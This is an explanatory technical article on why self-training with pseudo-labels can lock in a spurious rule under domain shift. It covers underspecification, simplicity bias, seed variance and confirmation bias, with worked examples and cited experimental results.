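# Why self-training on pseudo-labels can settle on a spurious rule under domain shift

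## What is self-training, and what changes when the target data differ from the labelled data?

Self-training is a machine-learning method in which a model learns from labelled examples, assigns its own labels to unlabelled examples, and then learns from both sets together. It is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one. It is useful mainly because photographs, recordings and text are plentiful, while hiring people to label them is expensive. Engineers also use self-training for the harder task of adapting a model to a different kind of data, for instance from computer-rendered images to photographs. Self-training characteristically fails at this task when the first model relies on a rule that fits every labelled example but gives wrong answers on the new data, because training on the model's own labels can then preserve or strengthen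 that rule.

Self-training dates back to 1965, when Scudder analysed a pattern-recognition machine that used its own output in place of a teacher. In 1995, Yarowsky used an iterative version to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words in unannotated English text. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) proposed a training term that rewards confident predictions on unlabelled data, and *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied self-training to deep neural networks.

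### How one round works

The *source* is the distribution that supplies the labelled data. The *target* is a different distribution on which the model must work, but from which the engineer has only unlabelled inputs. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* is the task of adapting a model under these conditions. A *pseudo-label* is a label that a model assigned to an unlabelled example.

Liu, Wang and Long (2021), in *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, write standard self-training as a single minimisation problem. With $n_s$ labelled source examples $(x_i^s, y_i^s)$ and $n_t$ unlabelled target inputs $x_j^t$, it reads

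$$\min_f \;\; \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s} \ell\big(f(x_i^s),\, y_i^s\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t} \ell\big(f(x_j^t),\, \hat y_j\big), \qquad \hat y_j = \arg\max_k f_s(x_j^t)_k .$$

Here $f_s$ is the source model, trained only with source labels, and $\hat y_j$ is the class to which $f_s$ gives the highest probability on target input $j$. The loss $\ell$ measures disagreement between a prediction and a label. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. The formula does not use the true target labels.

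1. The engineer trains $f_s$ on the labelled source examples.
2. The source model predicts a class for every target input, and its top class becomes the pseudo-label. If it gives a photograph 0.6 for "bus" and 0.4 for "truck", the pseudo-label is "bus", and the 0.4 drops out of the record.
3. The engineer trains a model $f$ on the source labels and the pseudo-labels together, treating both as true.
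4. The model $f$ replaces $f_s$ for use on the target.

Many systems repeat the round. The labelling model is called the teacher and the newly trained model the student. After each round, the student becomes the teacher and relabels the target data for the next student. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) describes a version in which the teacher labels clean images and the student learns to reproduce those labels from distorted copies. Lee's procedure relabels much more often, after every weight update. It also multiplies the second sum by a coefficient that rises from zero to 3 during training, so that the early pseudo-labels count for little.

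A *confidence threshold* is a cut-off below which the procedure discards pseudo-labels. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude the doubtful bus from training. In the survey *Self-Training*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) trace the practice to the assumption that a classifier makes most of its mistakes near its decision boundary, the place in the input space where its top answer switches from one class to another. They also warn that a very high threshold relies too much on the model's own measure of confidence.

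*Entropy minimisation* does without explicit labels. It trains the model to make confident predictions on unlabelled data, whatever those predictions are, by reducing the entropy of its output,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

For two classes, a prediction of 0.5 for each has an entropy of 0.69, while a prediction of 0.99 for one and 0.01 for the other has an entropy of 0.06. The entropy doesn't depend on which class gets the 0.99, so minimising it favours a confident mistake as much as an equally confident correct answer. Pseudo-labelling also pushes predictions towards these extremes, and under one relabelling schedule the two methods are the same.

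### Why it works when all the data come from one distribution

Lee's results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show that a model can learn from its own answers. With 100 labelled digits and the rest unlabelled, pseudo-labels reduced his network's test error from 21.9 to 16.2 per cent; with 600 labelled digits, they reduced it from 8.6 to 5.0 per cent. The labelled and unlabelled digits came from the same collection, which matters a great deal in explaining the improvement.

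Suppose the target data contain 1,000 very similar photographs of buses. The source model labels 900 of them "bus" and gives the other 100 various wrong labels. A student that treats such similar photographs alike must make roughly the same prediction for all of them, and the prediction with the lowest total loss gives "bus" a probability of 0.9. The student therefore averages out the source model's errors, and its top prediction is right for all 1,000 photographs, including the 100 that the source model mislabelled.

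Neural networks can learn from very noisy labels as long as the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled digits to MNIST for every correctly labelled one. This left about 11 correct labels in every 101, compared with 10.1 from random labelling alone, yet a small convolutional network still reached 91 per cent accuracy on clean test data. They also tried noise that favoured particular wrong classes, and performance held up until the most common wrong label became about as frequent as the correct one.

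Unlike those labels, pseudo-labels are never random draws. A trained classifier gives the same answer each time it receives the same input, so its mistakes depend on the input even when source and target are identical. For the averaging to work, inputs with wrong pseudo-labels must be similar to inputs with correct ones. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) build their theory on this condition in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, where correctly labelled neighbours can outweigh the mistakes if the student must give the same answer to neighbouring inputs. When the source model was trained on many examples like those it now labels, it makes few mistakes, and correctly labelled neighbours are easy to find. Amini and colleagues accordingly set up self-training with labelled and unlabelled inputs drawn from one distribution, and *SPA++* (2025), a paper on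 domain adaptation, lists that condition among the method's requirements, together with accurate initial predictions.

### How the target can differ from the source

Unsupervised domain adaptation drops the assumption of a single distribution, and the literature distinguishes several ways in which source and target can come apart.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, differs between source and target, while $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. *De-Simplifying Pseudo Labels to Enhancing Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) defines its problem this way. A typical case would be a detector trained on streets in clear weather and applied to streets in fog, since fog changes how a car looks but not its correct label.

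Under *label shift*, the frequency of each class changes but examples within a class look the same as before. This happens when a diagnostic model trained in a general practice is moved to a specialist clinic, where the same diseases occur in very different proportions.

The shift that matters most for spurious rules is a change in which features correlate with the label. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, divide the input into a *signal feature*, which determines the label on the target, and a *spurious feature*, which correlates with the label on the source but is independent of it on the target. They give the example of a labelled dataset for predicting reoffending, in which race correlates with reoffending only because of how the sample was selected. That correlation is absent in the wider population. Chen and colleagues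 point out that $p(y \mid x)$ itself can change in such cases, so they are not covariate shift, and correction methods that assume covariate shift don't apply.

### Errors that do not average out

Suppose two equally common classes are distinguished by a single measurement $x$. In the source data, $x$ follows a bell curve centred on 0 for class A and on 4 for class B, each with standard deviation 1, so the best rule assigns B whenever $x$ exceeds 2. In the target data, both curves are two units higher, centred on 2 and 6. The source rule now gives the wrong pseudo-label to half of class A and almost none of class B, an overall error rate of 25 per cent.

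For target inputs near $x = 3$, an ideal source model gives B a probability of 98 per cent, because a value of 3 is typical of B on the source. On the target, however, 98 per cent of the inputs at that value belong to A. The neighbours at 2.9 and 3.1 get the same wrong pseudo-label, so the student cannot correct the error by averaging over them, and a confidence threshold of 0.95 would let all of them through. Averaging can even add errors. If a source model labels 900 of 1,000 similar bus photographs "truck" and 100 "bus", a student that treats the photographs alike labels them all "truck", which raises the number of errors from 900 to 1,000.

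Yi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a general version for two bell-shaped classes in $d$ dimensions that shift by a common vector $\Delta$. They measure the harmful part of the shift by

$$\alpha = \frac{\Delta^\top(\mu_2-\mu_1)}{\lVert\mu_2-\mu_1\rVert^2},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the source centres of the classes. This is the movement along the line between the centres, as a fraction of their distance (0.5 in the calculation above). For any small $\delta$, a region exists in which the source classifier errs with probability at least $1-\delta$, as soon as $\alpha > \frac{1}{d}\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$. With 1,000 dimensions and an error rate of 99 per cent, a shift of half a per cent of the distance is enough. The proof obtains the factor $1/d$ by placing the centres $\sqrt d$ standard deviations apart,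 and the existence of a region does not make it a large one, although its share of the data grows with $\alpha$. The result still breaks an assumption behind most methods for learning from noisy labels, which is that each input's chance of a wrong label stays below one half. Yi and colleagues show that several loss functions designed to withstand label noise lose their guarantee in this region.

In *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that pseudo-label errors under shift are systematic, but they dispute how widely the theorem applies. They reasonably object that real classes rarely all move by the same vector, that a shift at right angles to the line between the class centres does no damage, and that practical systems train on a filtered part of the target data, while the theorem concerns all of it. Filtering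 can work only if confidence still separates right from wrong pseudo-labels after the shift, and Liu and colleagues measured whether it does.

One study trained an image classifier on VisDA-2017, a benchmark for adaptation from rendered objects to photographs, and resampled the data so that source and target either matched or differed. When they matched, the classes appeared in almost the same proportions among the pseudo-labels as among the true labels. Under covariate shift, four classes nearly vanished from the pseudo-labels. The total variation distance between the two sets of class proportions (half the sum of their absolute differences) stayed at about 0.26 throughout training, even as the pseudo-labels' error rate fell. When a class is under-represented, some of its examples must be mislabelled, so pseudo-label accuracy cannot exceed about 74 per cent while that gap persists. Confidence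 also became worse at separating correct pseudo-labels from wrong ones. The probability that a randomly chosen correct pseudo-label had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.89 without domain shift and 0.78 with it, where chance is 0.5.

The same pattern occurs in speech recognition. *Pseudo2Real* (2025), which studies recognition across accents, describes teacher models that consistently mistranscribe rare words or the sounds of an accent, and student models that learn these errors from them. Filtering by confidence reduces the noise but leaves the consistent errors in place.

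### An example with shapes and colours

The smallest case with a spurious feature has two properties with two values each. Every object is a circle or a square, and is either red or blue. The label is the shape. In the source data, all circles are red and all squares are blue, so colour always matches the label. In the target data, the four combinations are equally common, so colour is independent of shape. A model trained on the source data can follow the *colour rule*, which labels red objects "circle" and blue objects "square".

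| Target case | Share of source | Share of target | True label | Pseudo-label from the colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1/2 | 1/4 | circle | circle |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1/4 | circle | square (wrong) |
| Red square | 0 | 1/4 | square | circle (wrong) |
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/4 | square | square |

The colour rule and the shape rule both fit the labelled source data perfectly, a condition that researchers call underspecification. On the target, the shape rule still makes no mistakes, but the colour rule is wrong on half the examples, which is no better than tossing a coin.

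This example is consistent with covariate shift, because shape determines the label in both the source and the target. The source contains no red squares or blue circles, so it gives no evidence about how to label them. The relation between colour alone and the label does change from source to target.

The mistakes are completely systematic. Every red square receives the pseudo-label "circle", so adding more red squares would only add more of the same error. The class proportions don't reveal the problem either. Half the pseudo-labels are "circle" and half are "square", exactly as among the true labels, so the total variation distance, which revealed the problem on VisDA-2017, is zero here.

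## Why do several rules fit the same labelled data, and what decides which one a training run finds?

Four rules fit the source data in that example perfectly, because the data leave the labels of blue circles and red squares open. Besides the colour rule and the shape rule, one rule labels everything "circle" except blue squares, and another labels everything "square" except red circles. Each of these two additional rules is right on 75 per cent of the target. A *source solution* is any rule that fits the labelled source data perfectly, or as well as any other rule does. *Underspecification* means that the training data and objective admit several source solutions that behave differently on other data.

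The condition is not peculiar to neural networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic that has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people $I$ follows

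$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \Big(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\Big)\, I .$$

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. A disease with $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 4$ grows at a rate of 0.25 a day, and so does one with $\beta = 2.25$ and $D = 0.5$. If both run their course, the first infects about 15 per cent of the population at its peak and the second less than 1 per cent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early counts, the forecasts depended heavily on the starting value of $D$ used in the fitting.

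Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give a formal definition. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all models that a given architecture can express, and let $\mathcal{H}'$ be its largest subset whose members all satisfy

$$R(f, \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}) < \varepsilon_1, \qquad R(f, \mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}) < \varepsilon_2, \qquad P_{x}\big(\hat y_f(x) \neq \hat y_g(x)\big) \approx 1 \;\text{ for all } f \neq g .$$

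The risk $R$ is the average loss, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are small constants. The first two conditions require a good fit to the training and validation data, and the third requires any two members to give different predictions on inputs $x$ from outside the source distribution. The degree of underspecification is the ratio of volumes, $\text{vol}(\mathcal{H}')/\text{vol}(\mathcal{H})$.

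Taken literally, the third condition is too strict for the two-class tasks that Teney and colleagues discuss. If $f$ and $h$ both disagree with $g$ on every input, they must agree with each other, so at most two rules can qualify. Even the colour and shape rules would fail, since they disagree on only half the target data. The definition makes more sense if "almost always different" becomes "often different". In practice, Teney and colleagues count how many models they can train that fit the source data while relying on different features.

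### Why more of the same data does not help

A larger sample eliminates rules that fitted a small one by accident. If one source circle in a hundred were blue, a large enough sample would also contain many counterexamples to the colour rule. But if the source never produces a blue circle, the same four rules that fit a thousand source objects will also fit a million.

Teney and colleagues conclude that the missing knowledge often has to come from outside the dataset, because scaling up data and architectures cannot supply it. No single fixed preference would suit every task either. A model meant to recognise birds in unfamiliar places should use shape and ignore the background's colour and texture, whereas for traffic signs it makes sense to prioritise colour.

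More varied data can change which rule a model learns in a way that more of the same data does not. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on sequences in which particular tokens (the units of text a language model processes) were tied to particular roles. A model could succeed by learning an abstract rule or by learning which token goes with which role. The researchers then reversed the roles in the test prompts. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and the strictest link between token and role failed, while models with a larger vocabulary succeeded at every strength of that link. The larger vocabulary changed which rule the models learned, but it did not remove the underspecification, because both rules still fitted the training data.

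### Random and systematic selection

A *random seed* is a number that fixes the random parts of a training run, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the examples. When several rules score equally well on the training objective and the training procedure does not consistently favour any of them, the seed determines which one the model learns. Retraining with a new seed may therefore produce a different rule.

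In other cases the rules fit equally well, but training systematically favours one of them, for instance the one that uses the simpler feature. Every seed then leads to the same rule, and an engineer could easily mistake this agreement between runs for evidence that the rule is right.

D'Amour and colleagues treat disagreement between runs as the sign of underspecification. They contrast it with *structural* failure, in which the best rule on the source has to use the spurious feature. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that is otherwise absent from the photograph, so a model that ignored them would do worse on the source. Here too, all runs should show the same defect. Agreement between seeds is therefore hard to interpret. The source data may single out the right rule, they may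 reward the wrong one, or the learner may favour one of several rules that fit equally well.

### What happens when only the seed changes

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned (trained further from existing weights) 30 copies of Big Transfer, a larger classifier already trained on 300 million images. These copies differed in their fine-tuning seeds and the initialisation of their new weights. The tests included artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar kinds of object in varied settings. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs.

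| Test images | ResNet-50 | Big Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The spread in accuracy between ResNet-50 runs is more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. It is still small compared with the average drop of 56 percentage points, which all the runs share. Seeds therefore explain the slight differences between runs on pixelated images, but not why all the runs do badly. The differences on ObjectNet are smaller but probably real. If errors were distributed randomly among the runs, a spread as large as the one on ObjectNet would be rare (p = 0.002), while the spread on ordinary ImageNet would not be unusual (p = 0.20).

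The medical results are more mixed. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). In an exploratory analysis of ten copies of a skin-condition classifier, D'Amour and colleagues found suggestive evidence of systematic differences on only one skin type (p = 0.03).

A language experiment produced much larger differences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test pairs, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

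McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs for which the *lexical overlap heuristic* gives the wrong answer. This is the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its own words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, which swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with a mean of 19, where guessing would give 50. On pairs with a distracting prepositional phrase, it ranged from 4 to 76 per cent. But on pairs with passive sentences, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor", which does not imply "The student stopped the doctor", no model scored above 4 per cent.

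The same experiment therefore shows both random and systematic selection. A few reruns would have revealed the problem with swapped subjects, but a hundred reruns agreed on the wrong answer for nearly all the passives. Mean accuracy on the swaps was far below chance, which suggests a general leaning towards word overlap that varies in strength with the seed, rather than a random choice between two rules. The overlap rule also fits the ordinary test data slightly less well than the correct rule, because those data contain a few pairs in which the sentences overlap heavily but the first does not imply the second. All 100 models misjudged one such pair, in which two animals' names are swapped.

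McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that are equally attractive to the learner. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later support from Juneja and colleagues, who found that runs that handled overlap well and runs that relied on the heuristic occupied separate basins. Basins are regions of weight settings with low loss, separated by regions of higher loss.

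### Tasks built to have two exact solutions

In natural text, it is hard to know which rules fit the data equally well. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, avoided this difficulty with an artificial dataset for turning statements into questions. Its training questions fit both the correct grammatical rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a *linear rule*, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give different questions for a statement such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the linear rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the models reached 100 per cent accuracy on held-out questions that fit both rules.

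The same models also learned to copy statements unchanged, and these statements strongly affected which rule they used for questions. When none of the copied statements had a clause embedded in the middle, as in the unicorn example, all 50 seeds failed to learn the grammatical rule. When all of them did, the runs strongly favoured that rule. With a mixture, some runs settled on one rule and some on the other, with accuracies near 0 or 100 per cent on the separating statements, while others switched back and forth throughout training. Source accuracy stayed perfect throughout. The ambiguous questions were the same, but changing the copying task had made the choice of rule random instead of systematic.

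The architecture also affects which rule a training run finds. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, a string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a properly nested order, or had neither property, so a model could classify it correctly by counting the brackets or by checking their nesting. Every model reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on data of this kind. On strings with equal numbers but bad nesting, some models with two or three layers followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule, depending on the seed and the training settings. One-layer models did not learn the nesting rule with any seed.

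Some of those one-layer models classified the new strings by the first bracket alone. That rule gets half of the negative training strings wrong, so the models cannot have been using it on the training data. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that the finished network suppresses it only on familiar inputs. A trained model need not follow the same rule on every input.

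### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find rules based on simple features even when more complex features predict the label equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible by that feature. The simplest features separate the classes at a single threshold, which takes one piece. A feature on which the classes alternate in five bands needs four pieces.

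They prove a version of the effect for a network with one hidden layer. Of its $d$ inputs, the first equals −1 for one class and 1 for the other. The second equals 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other, and the remaining $d-2$ are noise. Either of the first two inputs is enough to determine the label. After a small number of gradient steps, with high probability, the weights from these two inputs to each of the $k$ hidden units satisfy

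$$|w_{1}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{2}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right).$$

The weight on the simple input is larger by a factor of at least about $\sqrt d$, and the weight on the second input hardly moves from its random starting value. The first gradient step shows roughly why. If the two classes are coded as −1 and 1, the average product of label and input is 1 for the simple input. For the second input it is 0, provided that input takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, so training initially pushes its weight in no particular direction. By the time the network could use the second input, the simple input has already brought the loss close to zero.

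Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in deeper networks. In one dataset, each of 50 features was enough to determine the label. One was simple and needed a single threshold, while the other 49 were complex, with five bands that alternated between the labels. To see which features a trained network relied on, they shuffled a feature's values across the examples, which broke its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, but shuffling all 49 complex features at once had no effect. A wide network gave the same result with 249 complex features. When they removed the simple feature, however, networks of the same kind used the complex ones to reach 100 per cent accuracy.

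Shah and colleagues also joined pairs of small images, a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the vehicles. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100, so a more accurate rule existed even on the source data. The networks still relied on the simple feature with every combination of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay the researchers tried.

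Rerunning the training does not help here. Shah and colleagues combined several independently trained networks, and the ensemble still relied only on the simplest feature.

How far these results extend to ordinary data is less clear. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the earlier evidence came from semi-synthetic datasets, where features are easy to define. Their own rigorous definition of simplicity bias and their results cover networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features tend to be the simple ones. Which rule is simple can also depend on the network. In the bracket experiments, weight decay, which penalises large weights and might seem to favour simplicity, encouraged counting in models with one or three layers and nesting in models with two.

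For the coloured shapes, the form of the input determines whether one rule is simpler than the other. If a network receives colour and shape as two numbers, each either −1 or 1, the rules are equally simple and nothing obvious favours either. Such exact ties are convenient for proofs, and Liu and colleagues use a network with many tied solutions to prove that standard self-training can fail. If the network receives photographs, it can read the colour from an average over pixels, but the shape only from their arrangement. The colour rule is then simpler, so simplicity bias should lead every run to it.

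### Does scale remove the problem?

Some recent work suggests that larger language models depend less on the random seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-token predictions differ between models trained with different seeds. After an earlier divergence, the larger models became more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones never did. Fehlauer and colleagues did not test whether the models also agree on data unlike their training data. Even if they do, convergence only makes the choice of rule less random, and the models could all share the same spurious rule.

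Larger models do not always give steadier results. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase recognition task. After correcting for the noise from a finite test set, the estimated standard deviation of the error rate was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models trained to add numbers were tested on longer numbers than those in training. Results across seeds fell into two groups, successes and failures, so the mean described neither group and a single run could easily mislead.

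We have no direct evidence about today's largest models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of the seed across 50 pretraining runs, but their largest model has 410 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial systems. Li and colleagues expect scale to reduce random variation without eliminating it, while Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to larger models. The argument from missing data, however, does not depend on size. A larger model may well prefer a better rule among those that fit the source data, perhaps because it has seen relevant examples in pretraining, but we still cannot tell from a narrow source dataset whether it does.

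### Before the first pseudo-label

In domain adaptation, the usual check on a source model is its accuracy on held-out source examples. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) explains why this check is not enough to choose between rules that fit the source. If two rules are each wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of source inputs, they can disagree on at most $2\varepsilon$ of them, since at least one rule is wrong wherever they differ. Two rules with 99.5 per cent accuracy therefore agree on at least 99 per cent of source inputs. This bound does not limit how often they disagree on target inputs that never occur in the source.

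Measurements mostly support this. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data by swapping nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The predictors' performance on British participants, who supplied the training data, had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with their performance on "non-British" participants. For the ResNet-50 and Big Transfer copies, ImageNet accuracy had no clear correlation with accuracy on any of the corrupted sets. ImageNet accuracy was a better guide to Big Transfer's results on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

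Testing several seeds and keeping the best is unreliable. Among the fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT, the top 15 per cent by validation score did only 0.09 per cent better than average on the test set, even without a domain shift. A seed that does well on a special test isn't necessarily good in general either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes cannot alter the prediction. On handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, but on the Mars Frost dataset the correlation between results on the two test sets fell as low as 31.1 per cent.

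A model's internal workings sometimes provide information that its accuracy doesn't. Li and colleagues could often use a model's attention patterns (how strongly the network weights each position in the input) on ordinary strings to predict which bracket rule it would apply to new ones. But to establish this connection, they needed a set of models whose behaviour on the new strings they already knew.

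Unlabelled target data can show that two rules that fit the source data disagree. Lee and colleagues imagine a source dataset with cows on grass and camels on sand, where one classifier uses the animal and another uses the background. The two disagree on a photograph of a cow in the desert, but a label for that photograph is needed to show which is right. Some methods train several different rules so that a person can choose between them with a few such labels. Standard self-training uses one source model and no target labels, so if that model uses the background, it labels the cow a camel and the next round trains on that label.

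## Why does a model trained on its own confident labels keep the rule it started with?

In the next round, the label for that photograph is "camel", so a model that calls the cow a camel makes no training error. The same holds for every target example. Suppose that training simply minimises the number of errors, and that the source model $f_s$ is a source solution. No rule makes fewer errors on the source labels, and $f_s$ makes none on the pseudo-labels, because they are its own top predictions. For any other rule $g$,

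$$\mathrm{err}_S(g) + \mathrm{dis}_T(g, f_s) \;\geq\; \mathrm{err}_S(f_s),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_S$ is the error rate on the source labels and $\mathrm{dis}_T$ is the fraction of target examples on which two rules disagree. The right-hand side is the joint loss of $f_s$ itself, so the source model already minimises that loss before retraining starts. Another rule can match it only by agreeing with it on every target example in the training set.

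A *fixed point* is a rule that self-training leaves unchanged when it starts with that rule. Every source solution is a fixed point of this procedure, whether it is right or wrong on the target. If the source model for the coloured shapes follows the colour rule, the four source solutions compare as follows.

| Rule | Errors on source labels | Disagreement with pseudo-labels | True accuracy on target |
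|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| "Circle" except for blue squares | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| "Square" except for red circles | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Shape | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The more accurate a rule is on the true labels, the higher its training loss. The shape rule, which makes no mistakes on the true labels, has the highest loss of the four rules.

### Why the loss can still fall

In practice, training minimises cross-entropy, which never reaches zero. If a two-class model gives its pseudo-label a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. Multiplying the model's logits (the outputs before their conversion to probabilities) by ten raises the probability to 0.98 and reduces the loss to 0.02 without changing the predicted class.

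Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, use this scaling in an argument about linear models with unbounded weights. If a model with weights $w$ and intercept $b$ gives every unlabelled example a non-zero score, then $(\alpha w, \alpha b)$ with a large enough $\alpha$ achieves the lowest possible loss on the pseudo-labels and classifies every input as before. Their argument uses a loss that reaches zero once an example is far enough from the boundary. With cross-entropy, the loss only approaches zero as $\alpha$ grows.

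Gradient descent can change the direction of the weights as well as their scale, which shifts the boundary. But a student that fits every pseudo-label can move its boundary only within the gaps between training examples. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the source model switches from class A to class B at 2, while the best switching point on the target is 4. With 1,000 target examples, the measurements near 2 are about 0.005 apart, so such a student with a single switching point must keep it almost exactly at 2.

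More generally, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pseudo-labels are wrong and the student disagrees with a fraction $\rho$ of them, its error rate on those examples is at least $\varepsilon - \rho$. If $\rho = 0$, it repeats every error. To reduce its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent, it must contradict at least a fifth of its pseudo-labels. The student in the bus example contradicted some of its labels only because it had to treat similar photographs alike.

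Some systems train on *soft* pseudo-labels, which keep the source model's probabilities instead of only its top class. If the student starts as a copy of the source model, it is then at an exact fixed point, even with cross-entropy loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the pseudo-label's, which is zero everywhere when the two models are identical. Kumar and colleagues therefore consider it essential to convert the probabilities into hard labels. Hard labels produce a gradient even when the student starts as a copy of the source model.

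### Confirmation bias

Researchers call this self-reinforcement *confirmation bias*. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues define it in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. They studied it without domain shift, mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their basic procedure updated soft pseudo-labels after every pass through the data and used an entropy term to push each label towards a single class.

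This procedure had an error rate of 11.4 per cent with 4,000 labelled images and 52.4 per cent with 500. A network trained on 500 labelled images alone had an error rate of 43.6 per cent in a separate comparison, which used different test images and more data augmentation. Despite those differences, the result suggests that the pseudo-labels made the network less accurate. Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's confidence in its wrong predictions increased greatly during training.

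They reduced the problem with two changes. They first used *mixup*, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels to discourage extreme confidence. With 500 labels, this lowered the error rate to 32.1 per cent. They then raised the number of labelled images in each batch of 100 from about one to at least 16, which lowered the error rate further to 13.7 per cent. The same settings worked less well with another network design, whose error rate was still 29.5 per cent because it fitted incorrect pseudo-labels without properly learning the labelled images.

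Extra labelled images help here because they come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, so training on them can correct the network's mistakes. When a spurious rule fits the source labels perfectly, putting more of those labels in each batch does not correct it.

### What can change the rule

Most practical systems use measures that can make the student differ from its teacher, such as penalising large weights, augmenting the data, starting a new student, stopping training early or relabelling repeatedly. None of these measures uses true target labels, so the change may not be an improvement.

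A weight penalty favours the rule with the smallest weights among those that fit. For the shapes, let $c$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue, let $s$ be 1 for circles and −1 for squares, and let a linear model predict "circle" when $w_c c + w_s s$ is positive. A source model with $w_c = 0.6$ and $w_s = 0.4$ uses both features but follows colour when they conflict, so all its pseudo-labels match the colour rule. The smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label are $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$, so the student ignores shape. If the source model had started with 0.4 on colour and 0.6 on shape, the same penalty would have removed colour.

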